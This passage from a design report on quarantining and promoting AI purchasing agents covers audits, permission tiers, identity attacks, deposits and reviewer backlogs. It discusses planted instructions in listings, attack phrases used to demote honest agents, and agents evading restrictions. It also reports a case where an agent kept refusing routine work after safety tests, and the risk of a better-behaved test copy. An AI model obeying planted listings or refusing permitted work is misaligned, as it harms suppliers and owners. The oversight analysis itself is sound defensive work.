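If scores decay by 1% a day, even a perfect agent needs a new audit every three weeks. Luck also has a large effect. On a test of 100 hostile inputs, an agent whose true score is 0.90 might score 0.87 and lapse after 8 days, or score 0.93 and last 15.

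Even if a model stays the same, its test result becomes a poorer guide as attackers find new tricks and suppliers change how they write listings. A marketplace could therefore tie some retests to events. When it discovers a new kind of hostile listing, it can test every admitted agent against it within days, whatever the dates on their certificates. Certificates still need expiry dates because the marketplace won't notice every change.

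### Random re-audits

Baxi adds surprise tests, so that an owner can't prepare an agent for a known date. At each time step, the chance of an audit is

1 − e^(−μd),

where d is the time since the last audit and μ sets how often audits happen, with a higher value for higher tiers. An agent that fails drops at once to the tier that its new scores support.

Suppose μ is 0.01 and the platform draws once a day. The chance of an audit is 1% on the first day and about 26% on the thirtieth, and the average wait is about 12.5 days. If the platform draws every hour with the same formula, the average wait falls to about 2.6 days, because the agent faces 24 chances a day instead of one. Baxi doesn't fix the length of a time step, so an auditor should check how often the platform's software draws.

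Frequent tests take staff time, and they may also make an agent refuse routine work. In *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, describes an agent that had routinely posted to a community platform for weeks but persistently refused to post after repeated adversarial safety tests. He calls this "safety overfitting". It is a single case, and he gives neither the number of tests nor a comparison with an untested agent. The agent attributed its refusals to the tests, but an agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

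The marketplace can avoid much of the problem by testing a copy of the purchasing agent and then deleting the copy's memory. The working agent never sees the tests, so it can't grow wary because of them or learn to recognise planted listings. The manufacturer has to cooperate, since the agent runs on its computers. The marketplace would still need a few unannounced tests of the working agent, in case the manufacturer supplied a better-behaved copy.

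### A gap between promotion and demotion

An agent close to a threshold may move between tiers from test to test. Suppose the purchasing agent resists 83% of hostile inputs in the long run and needs 80 out of 100 to keep its tier. It would fall below 80 in about 17% of tests by chance. Over six tests, it would have a 68% chance of being demoted at least once, even if it never changed.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a design that makes it harder to enter a tier than to stay in it. An agent moves up only if it scores five points above the lower limit of the new tier, and moves down if it scores below the lower limit of its current one. The design is meant to make it impossible for an agent at a boundary to flip between tiers, but this can still happen if the scores are noisy. The agent in the example would need 85 to regain its tier, and would reach that in about 35% of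 tests. The gap makes changes less frequent, but the agent also waits longer to recover from an unlucky result. A longer test reduces both the flipping and the wait.

*Trust Model*, an undated design document for a software project, has a stricter rule. An agent gets more autonomy for one type of task after 20 successful runs with no change reversed. If someone reverses one of its changes, the agent immediately drops one tier and cannot be promoted again for 30 days.

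Neither number would suit the marketplace. The purchasing agent places 20 orders a day, and an agent that fails on 5% of orders has a 36% chance of completing 20 without a fault. Demotion after a single fault would be too strict. An agent that fails on 1% of orders makes a mistake about every five days. With a 30-day wait after each one, it would spend at most about a seventh of its time in the higher tier, even if the marketplace considered a 1% failure rate acceptable.

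Separating serious faults from small ones would be better. Sending goods to an unknown address could justify demotion the first time it happens. For small faults, such as a wrong pack size, the marketplace could demote an agent that makes seven within 300 orders. An agent with a 1% failure rate would reach seven in about 3% of sets of 300 orders, and one with a 5% failure rate would do so in over 99%.

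### Approval for one task at a time

*Trust Model* is more useful as an example of promotion by task. Success with one type of task doesn't unlock another, and a person must always sign off on irreversible actions, however good the agent's record. In the Agentic Trust Framework, by contrast, promotion to Senior brings several new powers at once, including access to credentials and coordination with other agents. The purchasing agent may have earned permission to place larger stock orders without having shown how it deals with other agents.

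English Wikipedia has long approved editing bots task by task. The bot's operator publishes a request describing the task, and a group of experienced volunteers can allow a trial with a limited number of edits or days. Other editors can inspect every edit. The group then approves the bot, extends the trial or refuses the request. A substantially new task usually needs a new request. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or does something it wasn't approved to do.

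Trials are easier there than on a marketplace, because anyone can see a bad edit and restore the earlier text. The marketplace can't recall a custom part after production has started, but it can still copy the idea that approval covers a described task and shouldn't be extended to a different one because the first went well.

### The release procedure

The marketplace could release the purchasing agent in this order:

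1. Freeze the version. The manufacturer makes no changes to the model, instructions or tools until the decision.
2. Clean the memory. The marketplace and the manufacturer each delete the agent's free-text notes.
3. Run the final tests on the cleaned agent, including planted listings it has not seen.
4. Put together the record: clean orders of each kind, confirmed breaches, test results, and the kinds of work that the agent has not yet done.
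5. Get the signatures.
6. Replace the quarantine keys with new ones, set the first limits and enter an expiry date.

The cleaning has to come before the tests, so that the marketplace tests the same agent that it releases.

Woodruff's sign-off gate is a good starting point, but a marketplace also needs someone to represent its suppliers. The person who monitored the agent should confirm that the record is complete. A security specialist signs off on the tests, and the manager responsible for suppliers' losses signs off on the new exposure cap. The manufacturer accepts liability up to that cap. Staff who earn a commission on orders shouldn't have a vote, because every promotion could increase their pay. Anyone who refuses to sign should give a reason that the manufacturer can act on.

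The first permission to grant should be the one that has the most evidence behind it and risks the smallest irreversible loss. For this agent, that is permission to place larger orders for stock items.

| Step | What opens | What the marketplace needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock orders up to $400 each and $8,000 a day | A clean quarantine record for stock orders |
| 2 | A cap that doubles every 15 days, up to $64,000 a day | 300 orders at each cap without a serious fault |
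| 3 | Orders without the 24-hour hold | Few faults caught during the hold at the highest cap |
| 4 | Custom parts without approval | A long record of approved drafts for custom parts |
| 5 | Free-text messages to suppliers | A reviewed sample of messages that people approved |
| 6 | Sub-agents that can place orders | Registration and tests for each sub-agent |

At 20 orders a day, the agent completes 300 orders in 15 days. If the orders are varied, the record before each increase in the cap therefore supports a failure rate below 1%. Keeping the 24-hour hold during step 2 reduces the possible loss at the highest cap from $192,000 to $128,000.

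The marketplace should open one permission at a time, so that it knows where to look when something goes wrong. The manufacturer can stop at any step. If it buys only stock items, it can leave the permissions for custom parts and sub-agents closed, because it needs neither.

### What an update resets

When an agent's model version changes, *Trust Model* revokes every permission ceiling the agent has earned, and Baxi cancels its certificate. Both rules are safe and simple, but they could keep a good agent in quarantine for most of its life. If the purchasing agent needs 15 days to complete 300 orders in quarantine and another 45 to reach its highest cap, a developer that updates the model every 60 days would send it back to quarantine on the day it reached that cap.

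The marketplace could match the reset to the change:

| Change | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| New notes about suppliers | Everything | Nothing |
| Rewritten instructions | Stock orders, once the agent passes a replay of old orders and planted listings | Other permissions that the rewrite affects, until retested |
| New tool | Existing permissions | Nothing, but the tool starts in quarantine |
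| New model or model version | Owner checks and access to listings | All limits above the quarantine level, until retested |
| New owner | Nothing | Everything, because a different party is now liable |

The manufacturer can shorten the interruption by testing a new model before switching to it. For 15 days, the old version continues to order while the new one drafts the same orders in the simulator, which gives 300 pairs to compare. If the new version also passes the hostile tests, the marketplace could admit it with a daily cap of $16,000 instead of $4,000. This only works if the developer keeps the old model available. The simulator also can't show how the new version would respond to a late delivery.

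Some updates can't wait, such as a fix for a security flaw that attackers are already using. In these cases, the marketplace should immediately accept the new version under the quarantine limits and stop the old one.

The manufacturer may not know about every update, since the developer could change a rented model without changing its name. The contract should require a fixed version if the developer offers one. If the developer doesn't, the marketplace should keep the agent's caps lower and test the agent more often.

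### What sends an agent back

A platform should publish the events that cost an agent its permissions, together with the size of each loss. On the marketplace, these could be:

- a confirmed serious breach, which returns the agent to quarantine or leads to expulsion;
- a failed re-audit, which closes the permissions that the test covered;
- an unregistered change to the model, instructions or tools, which returns it to quarantine;
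- several confirmed complaints from suppliers about the same fault, which lower the cap on that kind of order;
- six months without an order, which require new tests before the agent resumes.

Baxi has another trigger worth copying. If an agent invents facts too often, the platform repeats all three robustness tests, because the same weakness may have affected the other scores.

The marketplace should temporarily lower an agent's cap while it reviews an alarm. Suppose a second check confirms one in seven alarms, as in the earlier example, and the review takes a day. Lowering the cap from $64,000 to $4,000 for that day prevents up to $60,000 of loss if the alarm is real, or up to about $8,600 per alarm on average. If the lower cap costs a harmless manufacturer $300 a day, false alarms cost an average of about $260 per alarm reviewed. The reduction is worth it if the marketplace restores the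 full cap the same day it finds that the alarm was false. If the agent instead had to regain the full cap gradually over 45 days, a false alarm could cost the manufacturer up to $13,500.

Lower limits have to take effect at once. In the AWS design, the software looks up an agent's current tier on every call, and the lookup typically takes less than ten milliseconds. If the marketplace instead issued a permission file valid for a day, the agent could keep using its old limits until the file expired.

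Attackers can also use automatic demotion against honest agents. AWS's software searches each tool call for phrases known from attacks, and a single match blocks the call and lowers the agent's trust score. A dishonest supplier could put such a phrase in a product name. If an honest agent copied the name into an order, the software would penalise the agent for the supplier's attack. The marketplace should still block the order, but it should find out who wrote the phrase before it marks the agent's record.

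### Outside review of permission increases

The marketplace earns more when agents buy more, so it has a reason to promote them too readily. Having its own staff sign off on promotions can't fully remove that conflict, so an outside reviewer should be able to see what the staff approved.

Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would examine each company's monitoring, the alignment of its models, and the restrictions and permissions of its internal agents, including whether the agents can get around them. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

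Much of the proposal also suits a marketplace. The reviewer would get the logs, the test results and the reasons behind each promotion, and could question the staff who signed off on it. If the marketplace withheld anything, it would have to explain why. The reviewer would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the marketplace could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. A named senior manager would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

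Charnock and colleagues want the assessment to run continuously, and accept periodic reviews only as an interim measure. A marketplace with 16 agents in quarantine probably can't justify a permanent evaluator, but it could arrange a review every quarter and an extra one after a serious incident or a major change to the rules. The reviewer should see the case for the largest increases in access, such as letting the first agent order custom parts without approval, before the marketplace grants them.

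The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer can access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A reviewer who sees only the marketplace's summary of each promotion would also lack direct access to the evidence.

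Outsiders with this much access may also see suppliers' private prices. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, limits on what evaluators may take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. These precautions and the time staff spend answering questions add to the cost.

Promotions are few enough that the reviewer may not need to rely on samples. Suppose the marketplace approves 40 promotions in a quarter, and two of them were mistakes. A random sample of 10 has about a 44% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 20 has about a 76% chance. Reading all 40 at an hour each would take one person a working week.

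## Agents that abandon a bad record and reapply

A platform can lower an agent's caps or expel it, but these threats are weak if the owner can reapply under a new name. Suppose the marketplace expels a purchasing agent because its owner took delivery of goods and never paid for them. If the owner can register a new agent for free in ten minutes, the owner mainly loses the time the new agent spends in quarantine.

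Such a threat works on owners. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a listing does so without considering future profits, so the value of a good record can prevent that fault only by giving the owner a reason to fix the agent. The theory below is about owners who cheat on purpose or neglect their agents to save money.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online markets and forums where people can freely change their names. In their model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each round and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheater with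 a new name.

If names are permanent, a single round of punishment is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can get new names for free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would end all cooperation.

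A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. If 10% of players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A player who cheats and changes names then loses as much in the next round, on average, as the cheating gained. The average payoff falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α),

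or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes. As long as names are free, some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable.

The proof assumes that players don't know when they will leave and that the public record is complete and true. On the marketplace, an owner may know it is about to close, and a supplier may file a false complaint. In the model, records also serve only to motivate good conduct, whereas the marketplace quarantines the purchasing agent mainly to find out how it handles hostile listings. Permanent names would remove the need for dues, but the marketplace would still need probation to find this out.

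Friedman and Resnick also find that dues are more efficient than a slow start with low stakes, because dues transfer value from newcomers to established players, while a slow start prevents some worthwhile trades. They cite online trading of Magic cards, where a trader without a reputation had to send the card first. The marketplace could similarly make new buyers pay in advance. This would stop an owner from taking goods without paying, so the marketplace could allow larger orders during probation. But the manufacturer would bear the risk that a supplier fails to deliver, and suppliers who like being paid early would have a reason to oppose the agent's release.

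### What many false identities do

An owner can also use several names at once. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asks how a computer on a network can know that two names belong to two different parties. His model is generous to the defender. Every message arrives, and nobody can break the encryption. However, no central authority vouches for anyone, so the only direct way for two parties to show that they are distinct is to do something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proves four results:

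- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least ten participants.
- If names take the test at different times, one attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of names.
- If a newcomer needs q accepted names to vouch for it, q colluding attackers can bring in any number of false names.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can get about n/q names accepted, where n is the number of honest participants. With 1,000 participants and ten vouchers per newcomer, that is 100 names.

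A test that demands computing power would therefore exclude small developers long before it hindered a rich attacker. The third result is a reason not to let admitted agents vouch for new ones.

Douceur concludes that large systems need a central authority to certify identities. The marketplace can be that authority, but its certificates are only as reliable as the evidence they are based on. Douceur describes a storage system that identified computers partly by their network addresses, and warns that a proposed privacy feature would have undermined this method by making addresses easier to change. A marketplace that relies on a company register has the same problem if anyone can register a company online in an hour.

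False identities also weaken other parts of the quarantine. If each owner can spend $4,000 a day, ten false owners can spend $40,000 a day. If an owner enters 20 agents under different names and each fails on 1% of its orders, there is a 63% chance that at least one completes 300 orders without a failure.

### How large a temptation probation can deter

The following calculation shows how much an owner loses by betraying the marketplace and starting again. Full access is worth v a week to the owner, and probation, which lasts T weeks, is worth w a week. A payment one week from now is worth d times the same payment today, where d is below 1.

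An honest owner with a released agent gets v every week. An owner who cheats this week and reapplies gets w for the next T weeks, then v again. The cheat therefore loses v − w in each of those T weeks, which is worth

(v − w) × (d + d² + … + dᵀ) = d(v − w)(1 − dᵀ) ÷ (1 − d)

today. Cheating doesn't pay if the immediate gain is no larger than this.

With illustrative values of v = $100, w = $10, d = 0.95 and T = 8, the limit is about $576. An honest newcomer loses the same $90 a week, but the loss starts now instead of next week, so it comes to $606.

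| Length of probation | Largest gain it deters | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $317 | $334 |
| 8 weeks | $576 | $606 |
| 26 weeks | $1,259 | $1,326 |
| 52 weeks | $1,591 | $1,675 |
| Endless | $1,710 | $1,800 |

Whatever T the marketplace sets, the cost to an honest newcomer is the deterred gain divided by d, so each extra dollar of deterrence costs each honest newcomer slightly more than a dollar. Endless probation only triples the limit for an eight-week probation. Expelling the owner permanently, if the marketplace could enforce it, would raise the limit to $1,900, because the owner would also lose the $10 a week.

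These amounts are small next to what an owner could steal. Three days of unpaid orders at $4,000 a day are worth $12,000, about 21 times the eight-week limit and seven times the endless one. The gap is large because a thief keeps the whole value of the goods rather than the margin an honest owner earns.

The result also depends on how long the owner expects to stay. A weekly discount factor of 0.95 is far too low to reflect interest alone, but it would fit an owner who sees a 5% chance each week that its business on the marketplace will end. If that chance is 20% (d = 0.80), eight weeks of probation deter cheating for gains of up to about $300, and endless probation raises that limit only to $360. Lengthening probation therefore adds the least deterrence for owners who are about to leave, who also have the most reason to cheat.

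An owner has even less to lose while the agent is still on probation. An owner who cheats in the first week and reapplies delays the agent's release by one week, which costs about $60. The loss is about $258 in the fourth week and reaches $576 only in the last week. At the start of probation, the marketplace therefore has to rely almost entirely on its exposure cap and its contract with the owner.

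The calculation assumes that the marketplace detects every betrayal. If it detects only half of them, the eight-week limit falls to $288. The calculation also assumes that the owner has one identity at a time. An owner with a second agent that has already completed probation can switch to it the next day, and put a third through probation while trading normally. The threat of another eight weeks of probation would hardly deter that owner.

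### Binding the agent to its owner

The most direct remedy is to attach the record to the owner. If the manufacturer's agent is expelled, the manufacturer's next agent starts with the same record, even under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues propose responding to a breach of trust by revoking the agent's credentials, freezing its deposit and marking its whole transaction history for investigation. These steps matter more when the marketplace also knows whom to bill for the loss. The manufacturer has a factory and a signed contract, so a $12,000 claim threatens it more than eight weeks of small orders.

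An owner without a factory might set up a new company instead. If that costs $1,000, including the marketplace's identity check, the eight-week limit rises from $576 to $1,576. The marketplace can make this harder by asking who controls the company and comparing its bank account and delivery address with those of expelled owners. A matching address is fairly good evidence because stolen goods need a delivery address. But honest companies may share a warehouse, so the marketplace should ask questions about a match before refusing the company.

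Verification reduces privacy. The marketplace must store documents that someone could steal, and a supplier that sees the manufacturer's name on every enquiry could guess what the manufacturer plans to build. The marketplace can reduce the second problem by verifying the owner itself and showing suppliers a lasting pseudonym until they accept an order. Ford and Strauss, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person so that each gets exactly one online persona.

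Friedman and Resnick describe a way to do this with cryptography. Each person can get one certificate for a given market:

1. The applicant creates a pseudonym and disguises it mathematically, much like sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper.
2. The applicant signs the request with a real identity and sends it to an intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has no certificate for the market yet, and signs the disguised pseudonym without being able to read it.
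4. The applicant removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid on the pseudonym.

The intermediary could still guess who is behind a pseudonym if it appears on the market right after a request, so applicants would have to wait a random amount of time before using theirs. A certificate that covers several markets makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also lets observers connect activities that the owner would rather keep separate.

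This method preserves the record without revealing the owner, but the marketplace couldn't use it to find the owner and demand payment, so it would suit small orders, or larger ones covered by a deposit. A mistaken expulsion would follow an honest owner permanently, so the marketplace would need an appeal procedure and an expiry date for old offences.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss proof that each account belongs to a different human, for use in markets that distribute shares or benefits to people. One method scans the iris, and another relies on connections to people the system has already verified. Neither fits the manufacturer well, because the manufacturer is a company and one person may honestly run several companies. Both would also exclude some legitimate users, such as people who refuse a scan or know nobody in the network. Ordinary document checks also exclude developers in countries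 whose papers the marketplace doesn't accept.

### Deposits

A deposit that the owner forfeits for misconduct adds directly to the deterrent. With eight weeks of probation, deterring a theft of $12,000 requires a deposit of at least $11,424. If the marketplace notices only 80% of thefts, the deposit must be at least $14,424, because the deposit and the lost weeks together must be worth $15,000.

An honest owner eventually gets the deposit back, so the main cost is tying up the money. At 10% interest, tying up $11,424 costs about $1,142 a year. Probation would cost the owner $606 but deter only a twentieth as much. However, a small developer may not be able to raise the deposit at all. At the highest cap, it would have to cover about $192,000, and few small firms could leave that much on deposit.

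Friedman and Resnick make a similar objection to entry fees. In their example, 10% of players leave each round, and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and paying again, but a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from the whole game, so poor players would stay away. Differences in wealth cause the same problem for deposits, though less severely because deposits are refunded.

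Friedman and Resnick see an advantage in fees because nobody has to judge whether a player misbehaved. The marketplace already makes such judgements, so it can use deposits, but owners need protection from mistaken judgements. Tomašev and colleagues would hold the deposit in escrow and release it to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. The marketplace shouldn't keep forfeited money, because it would then profit from finding fault. Tomašev and colleagues would also require the deposit only before high-consequence tasks. A small developer's agent could then place $200 orders without a deposit, and the developer would pay one only when the agent starts to order custom parts.

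A deposit requires little personal information, so it protects privacy better than an identity check. It also works against an owner who keeps spare agents, as long as the marketplace charges a separate deposit for each agent.

### Limits per owner

An owner-wide spending cap is not enough to deal with reapplication. The marketplace also has to limit how many agents an owner has on probation and how often the owner may apply each year. An owner limited to two applications a year could not enter 20 weak agents and wait for one to pass by luck. After an expulsion, the marketplace should freeze the owner's other agents until it finishes investigating, since one of them may be a reserve meant to replace the expelled agent.

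These limits only work if the marketplace knows which applicants share an owner. To find out, it has to ask about shareholders and parent companies, which honest owners may regard as confidential. The limits could also hurt small developers that rent agents from a shared provider. If one provider runs agents for 200 workshops and the marketplace counts the provider as the owner, all 200 share one cap and any bad record. The marketplace should apply the limits to each workshop that accepts liability, and set a separate, higher limit for the provider in case one fault affects all the workshops.

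| Remedy | Cost to privacy | Cost to small developers | Cost to open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified owner | The marketplace stores identity documents | Fees and paperwork | People without accepted papers stay out |
| Deposit | Low | Money tied up for months | Owners who can't raise it stay out of larger trades |
| Limits per owner | The marketplace has to trace company links | Customers of one provider may share a cap | Owners with many honest agents have to wait |

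The purchasing agent's owner is known and can pay, so the marketplace could do without a deposit and rely on liability, the owner-wide cap and the manufacturer's record. If the marketplace can't sue an owner, it should ask for a deposit or payment in advance, or keep the caps low enough that there is little to steal.

### Relationships that start small

An owner has little to lose at the start of probation, so it makes sense for an agent's limits to start low and rise with its record. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) gives a theoretical basis for this. In its model, two partners are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. Watson shows that an equilibrium in which they start small is the only one that satisfies a strict condition on renegotiation. Low initial stakes limit the loss from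 an early betrayal, and rising stakes make future cooperation worth more than betraying now.

His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, looks for the most efficient equilibria. In these, partners quickly reveal whether they are trustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. Sorting is slower under the renegotiation condition. This may mean the marketplace should publish its schedule of rising caps and keep to it, because a schedule that the two sides can reopen at any time may sort owners more slowly.

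Laboratory experiments with people support part of this theory. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of people play two rounds of a game. In each round, each player could keep a sum of tokens or give the partner three times as much. The sums for the two rounds added up to ten tokens. In an earlier experiment with 110 people, a computer had split the ten tokens between the rounds at random. In the new one, 66 people chose the split themselves, and one player's choice was picked at random for each pair.

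Pairs earned most when the first stage carried about a third of the stakes. If the first stage is much smaller, a dishonest player gives up almost nothing by cooperating, so cooperation reveals little. Players also learned to start small. Among the 44 people who played 20 games, the share whose average choice was to start small rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In the last ten games, pairs who set their own stakes earned about 10% more than pairs whose stakes were set by the computer. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that choosing a sensible split may itself signal good intentions, but leave the question open.

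The marketplace's plan to raise the daily cap from $4,000 to $8,000 at release happens to match the one-third split. This is only weak support for the plan, because the experiment had two stages and probation has hundreds of orders. The experiment's result suggests that a quarantine with one-dollar orders would reveal very little about a dishonest owner.

Starting small can also be wasteful. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) ran a repeated game in which a sender decides how far to trust a receiver, who then either returns the trust or defaults. The sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only no or high trust in the binary version. The experiment had four pairs of treatments and 684 participants. In each treatment, one of the eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust.

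In theory, which version is better depends on how many receivers are trustworthy. With the basic payoffs, a sender in the binary game gets 24 a round without trust, 56 if the receiver returns high trust and 0 if the receiver defaults. Trusting at once is then worthwhile if at least 16% of receivers are trustworthy. Below that share, small steps allow cooperation that would otherwise be impossible, unless trustworthy receivers are so rare that even low trust is too risky. Above 16%, small steps may only delay the larger gains.

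The results broadly agreed. Gradual trust raised the joint earnings of senders and receivers in only one of the four pairs. In that pair, trust brought the sender relatively little, and three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted. In the other three, the gradual option made no difference or lowered joint earnings, because most senders in the binary game trusted their partners anyway.

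The 16% threshold can't be applied to the marketplace, where one harmful agent can cost far more than many harmless ones earn. The experiments also didn't let cheats return under new names. The comparison is still relevant to how fast the marketplace should raise its caps. When an owner is verified and can pay for losses, low caps add less protection but still hold back good trades. The marketplace can therefore raise caps faster for the manufacturer than for an owner it knows only by a pseudonym.

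## Harmless agents held too long

Raising caps slowly delays a harmless agent by a known amount, but other delays have no planned end. If the purchasing agent needs 15 days for its 300 orders but spends six weeks in quarantine, it may spend up to 27 of those days waiting for something else. Some delay is unavoidable, because a harmless new agent looks much like a harmful one until it has done some work. The delay is a flaw in the quarantine when the agent has already supplied the evidence that it is harmless, or has no way to supply it.

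### How an agent gets stuck

A platform can set a release requirement that its own limits make impossible to meet. Suppose the marketplace requires a clean record with new suppliers but lets quarantined agents order only from suppliers it already trusts. The purchasing agent could place thousands of correct orders without getting any closer to release. The Agentic Trust Framework's requirement of a calculated return on investment can cause the same problem, because an agent limited to $200 orders may save its owner very little before its release.

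This has happened with software packages. pnpm installs JavaScript packages from npm, a public registry. Since November 2025 it has offered an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, traced many of the refusals to one security fix. A maintainer of semver, a widely used package, had published the fix for an older version by hand in 2023, without the signed build record that came with newer versions. pnpm refused the fix as a possible takeover, and also refused the latest versions of other packages that depended on it. The developers of those packages couldn't supply the missing record themselves.

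In April 2026, pnpm blocked a similar fix to another package, uuid. This time the maintainers repaired the fault by reissuing the fix through their usual automated process five days later, and pnpm accepted it.

The price of a certificate can also keep a harmless agent in quarantine. Suppose a robustness certificate costs $15,000 and lasts a year. The manufacturer's agent places about 5,000 orders a year, so the certificate adds about $3 to each. A workshop whose agent places 500 orders a year would pay $30 more per order, or 15% of a $200 order. The workshop's agent may be just as safe, but its owner would probably leave it in quarantine or withdraw it.

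An alarm can keep an agent in quarantine for months if nobody has the authority to close the alarm. Reviewers also have a reason to leave it open, because they will probably have to explain their decision if they release a harmful agent, whereas holding a harmless one for another month may go unnoticed.

Blocks on whole groups are especially hard to end. In June 2024 the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software, stopped accepting new Outlook and Hotmail addresses because bots were registering accounts in bulk (PyPI, *Prohibiting Outlook email domains*, 2024). Harmless users of those services could do nothing about the bots. PyPI accepted the addresses again more than two years later, once it had a better way to check the reputation of individual addresses. In *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), PyPI says it hopes to reverse a similar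 block on another provider "at some point in the future".

### When reviewers can't keep up

By Little's law, the number of agents in quarantine equals the number that arrive each week multiplied by the average stay in weeks. If 40 agents arrive each week and stay for six weeks, quarantine holds 240.

This only holds if as many agents leave as arrive. If 40 agents arrive each week and reviewers can close only 30 cases, the backlog grows by 10 a week, even when all 40 have perfect records.

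| Weeks since the backlog began | Agents waiting for a decision | Extra wait for the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 130 | 4.3 weeks |
| 26 | 260 | 8.7 weeks |
| 52 | 520 | 17.3 weeks |

Halving the probation to three weeks would reduce the original 240 agents to 120, but the backlog would still grow by 10 a week. The backlog also adds risk because waiting agents continue to place orders. At $12,000 of exposure each, 260 waiting agents could misspend about $3.1 million.

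Closing exactly 40 cases a week wouldn't be enough either, because some weeks bring more applicants and some cases take longer. In the simplest queueing model, where both vary at random, the average wait in weeks is

λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of arrivals a week and μ is the number of cases the reviewers can close. With 40 arrivals, a capacity of 41 gives an average wait of almost seven days. A capacity of 44 reduces it to about a day and a half, and a capacity of 50 to about half a day. The marketplace therefore needs some reviewers who are not always busy, which may be hard to justify to whoever pays them.

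At four hours per review, closing 44 cases a week takes 176 hours, compared with 120 hours for 30 cases. Cutting each review to 2.7 hours would fit all 44 into 120 hours, but rushed reviewers miss more. Keeping unnecessary cases out of the queue is better. At entry, software can reject applicants that lack a stop command, and the marketplace can admit agents whose risk is clearly low.

The number of arrivals can change quickly. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year, or about 360 a day. By April 2026 the figure was 700–800 a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Long backlogs can be cleared, however. By December 2025 PyPI had cleared a nine-month backlog of requests to take over abandoned project names, and was giving a first response in less than a week on average.

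### Who pays for the delay

When a harmless agent is held too long, its owner is the first to lose money. In the earlier example, full access was worth $100 a week to an owner and probation $10, so each week of delay costs the owner $90. If 98% of the 240 agents in quarantine are harmless, their owners together lose about $21,000 a week. Part of this loss is the price of entry for every honest newcomer, but the part caused by a backlog adds no safety.

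The manufacturer's buyer has to place the larger orders by hand, and suppliers lose sales. People outside the dispute can lose more than the party the platform blocked. Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules* summarises a report that Microsoft rejected legitimate messages, including invoices and login emails, for much of a week. The block therefore also affected customers waiting for those messages.

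The platform loses fees and may also lose control of the agent. If the quarantine takes too long, the manufacturer's buyer could give the agent a personal login, and the agent would then look like a human customer to the marketplace. pnpm lets users exempt releases from its rule. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 37.1% had exempted some releases, and 994 had exempted the blocked semver fix by name. Those 994 exemptions were narrow, but 290 projects exempted whole packages. A project that exempted the whole axios package to get a legitimate release that pnpm had blocked would also have accepted a malicious release that an attacker published later. A false hold can therefore lead people to weaken the check that would have caught a real attack.

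Some researchers ask whether confinement could also harm the agent itself. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that treats confinement and surveillance of AI systems as harms that need a justification, although both are standard tools of oversight. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could harm them, which puts their welfare partly in tension with safety. Whether AI systems have welfare is very uncertain, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that people could neglect systems that matter morally or protect systems that don't. The possibility of harm to agents gives the marketplace another reason to end holds that serve no purpose, though the owners' losses already justify ending them. It is much too uncertain to justify releasing an agent that may harm suppliers.

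### When safe agents leave

Tomašev and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which agents that skip safety checks undercut safer ones. This can leave the market as a whole worse off. Suppose the checks add $1 to the cost of each order, and an agent that skips them causes suppliers an average loss of $3 per order. A manufacturer that uses the unchecked agent saves $1 per order, but the manufacturer and its suppliers together lose $2.

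Tomašev and colleagues propose a higher price for certified agents. That would work here only if the manufacturer gained more than $1 per order by choosing the safer agent, perhaps through a smaller deposit or faster promotion. The researchers would also charge agents for the costs they impose on others. A $3 charge on each of the unchecked agent's orders would make it $2 more expensive than the safer one.

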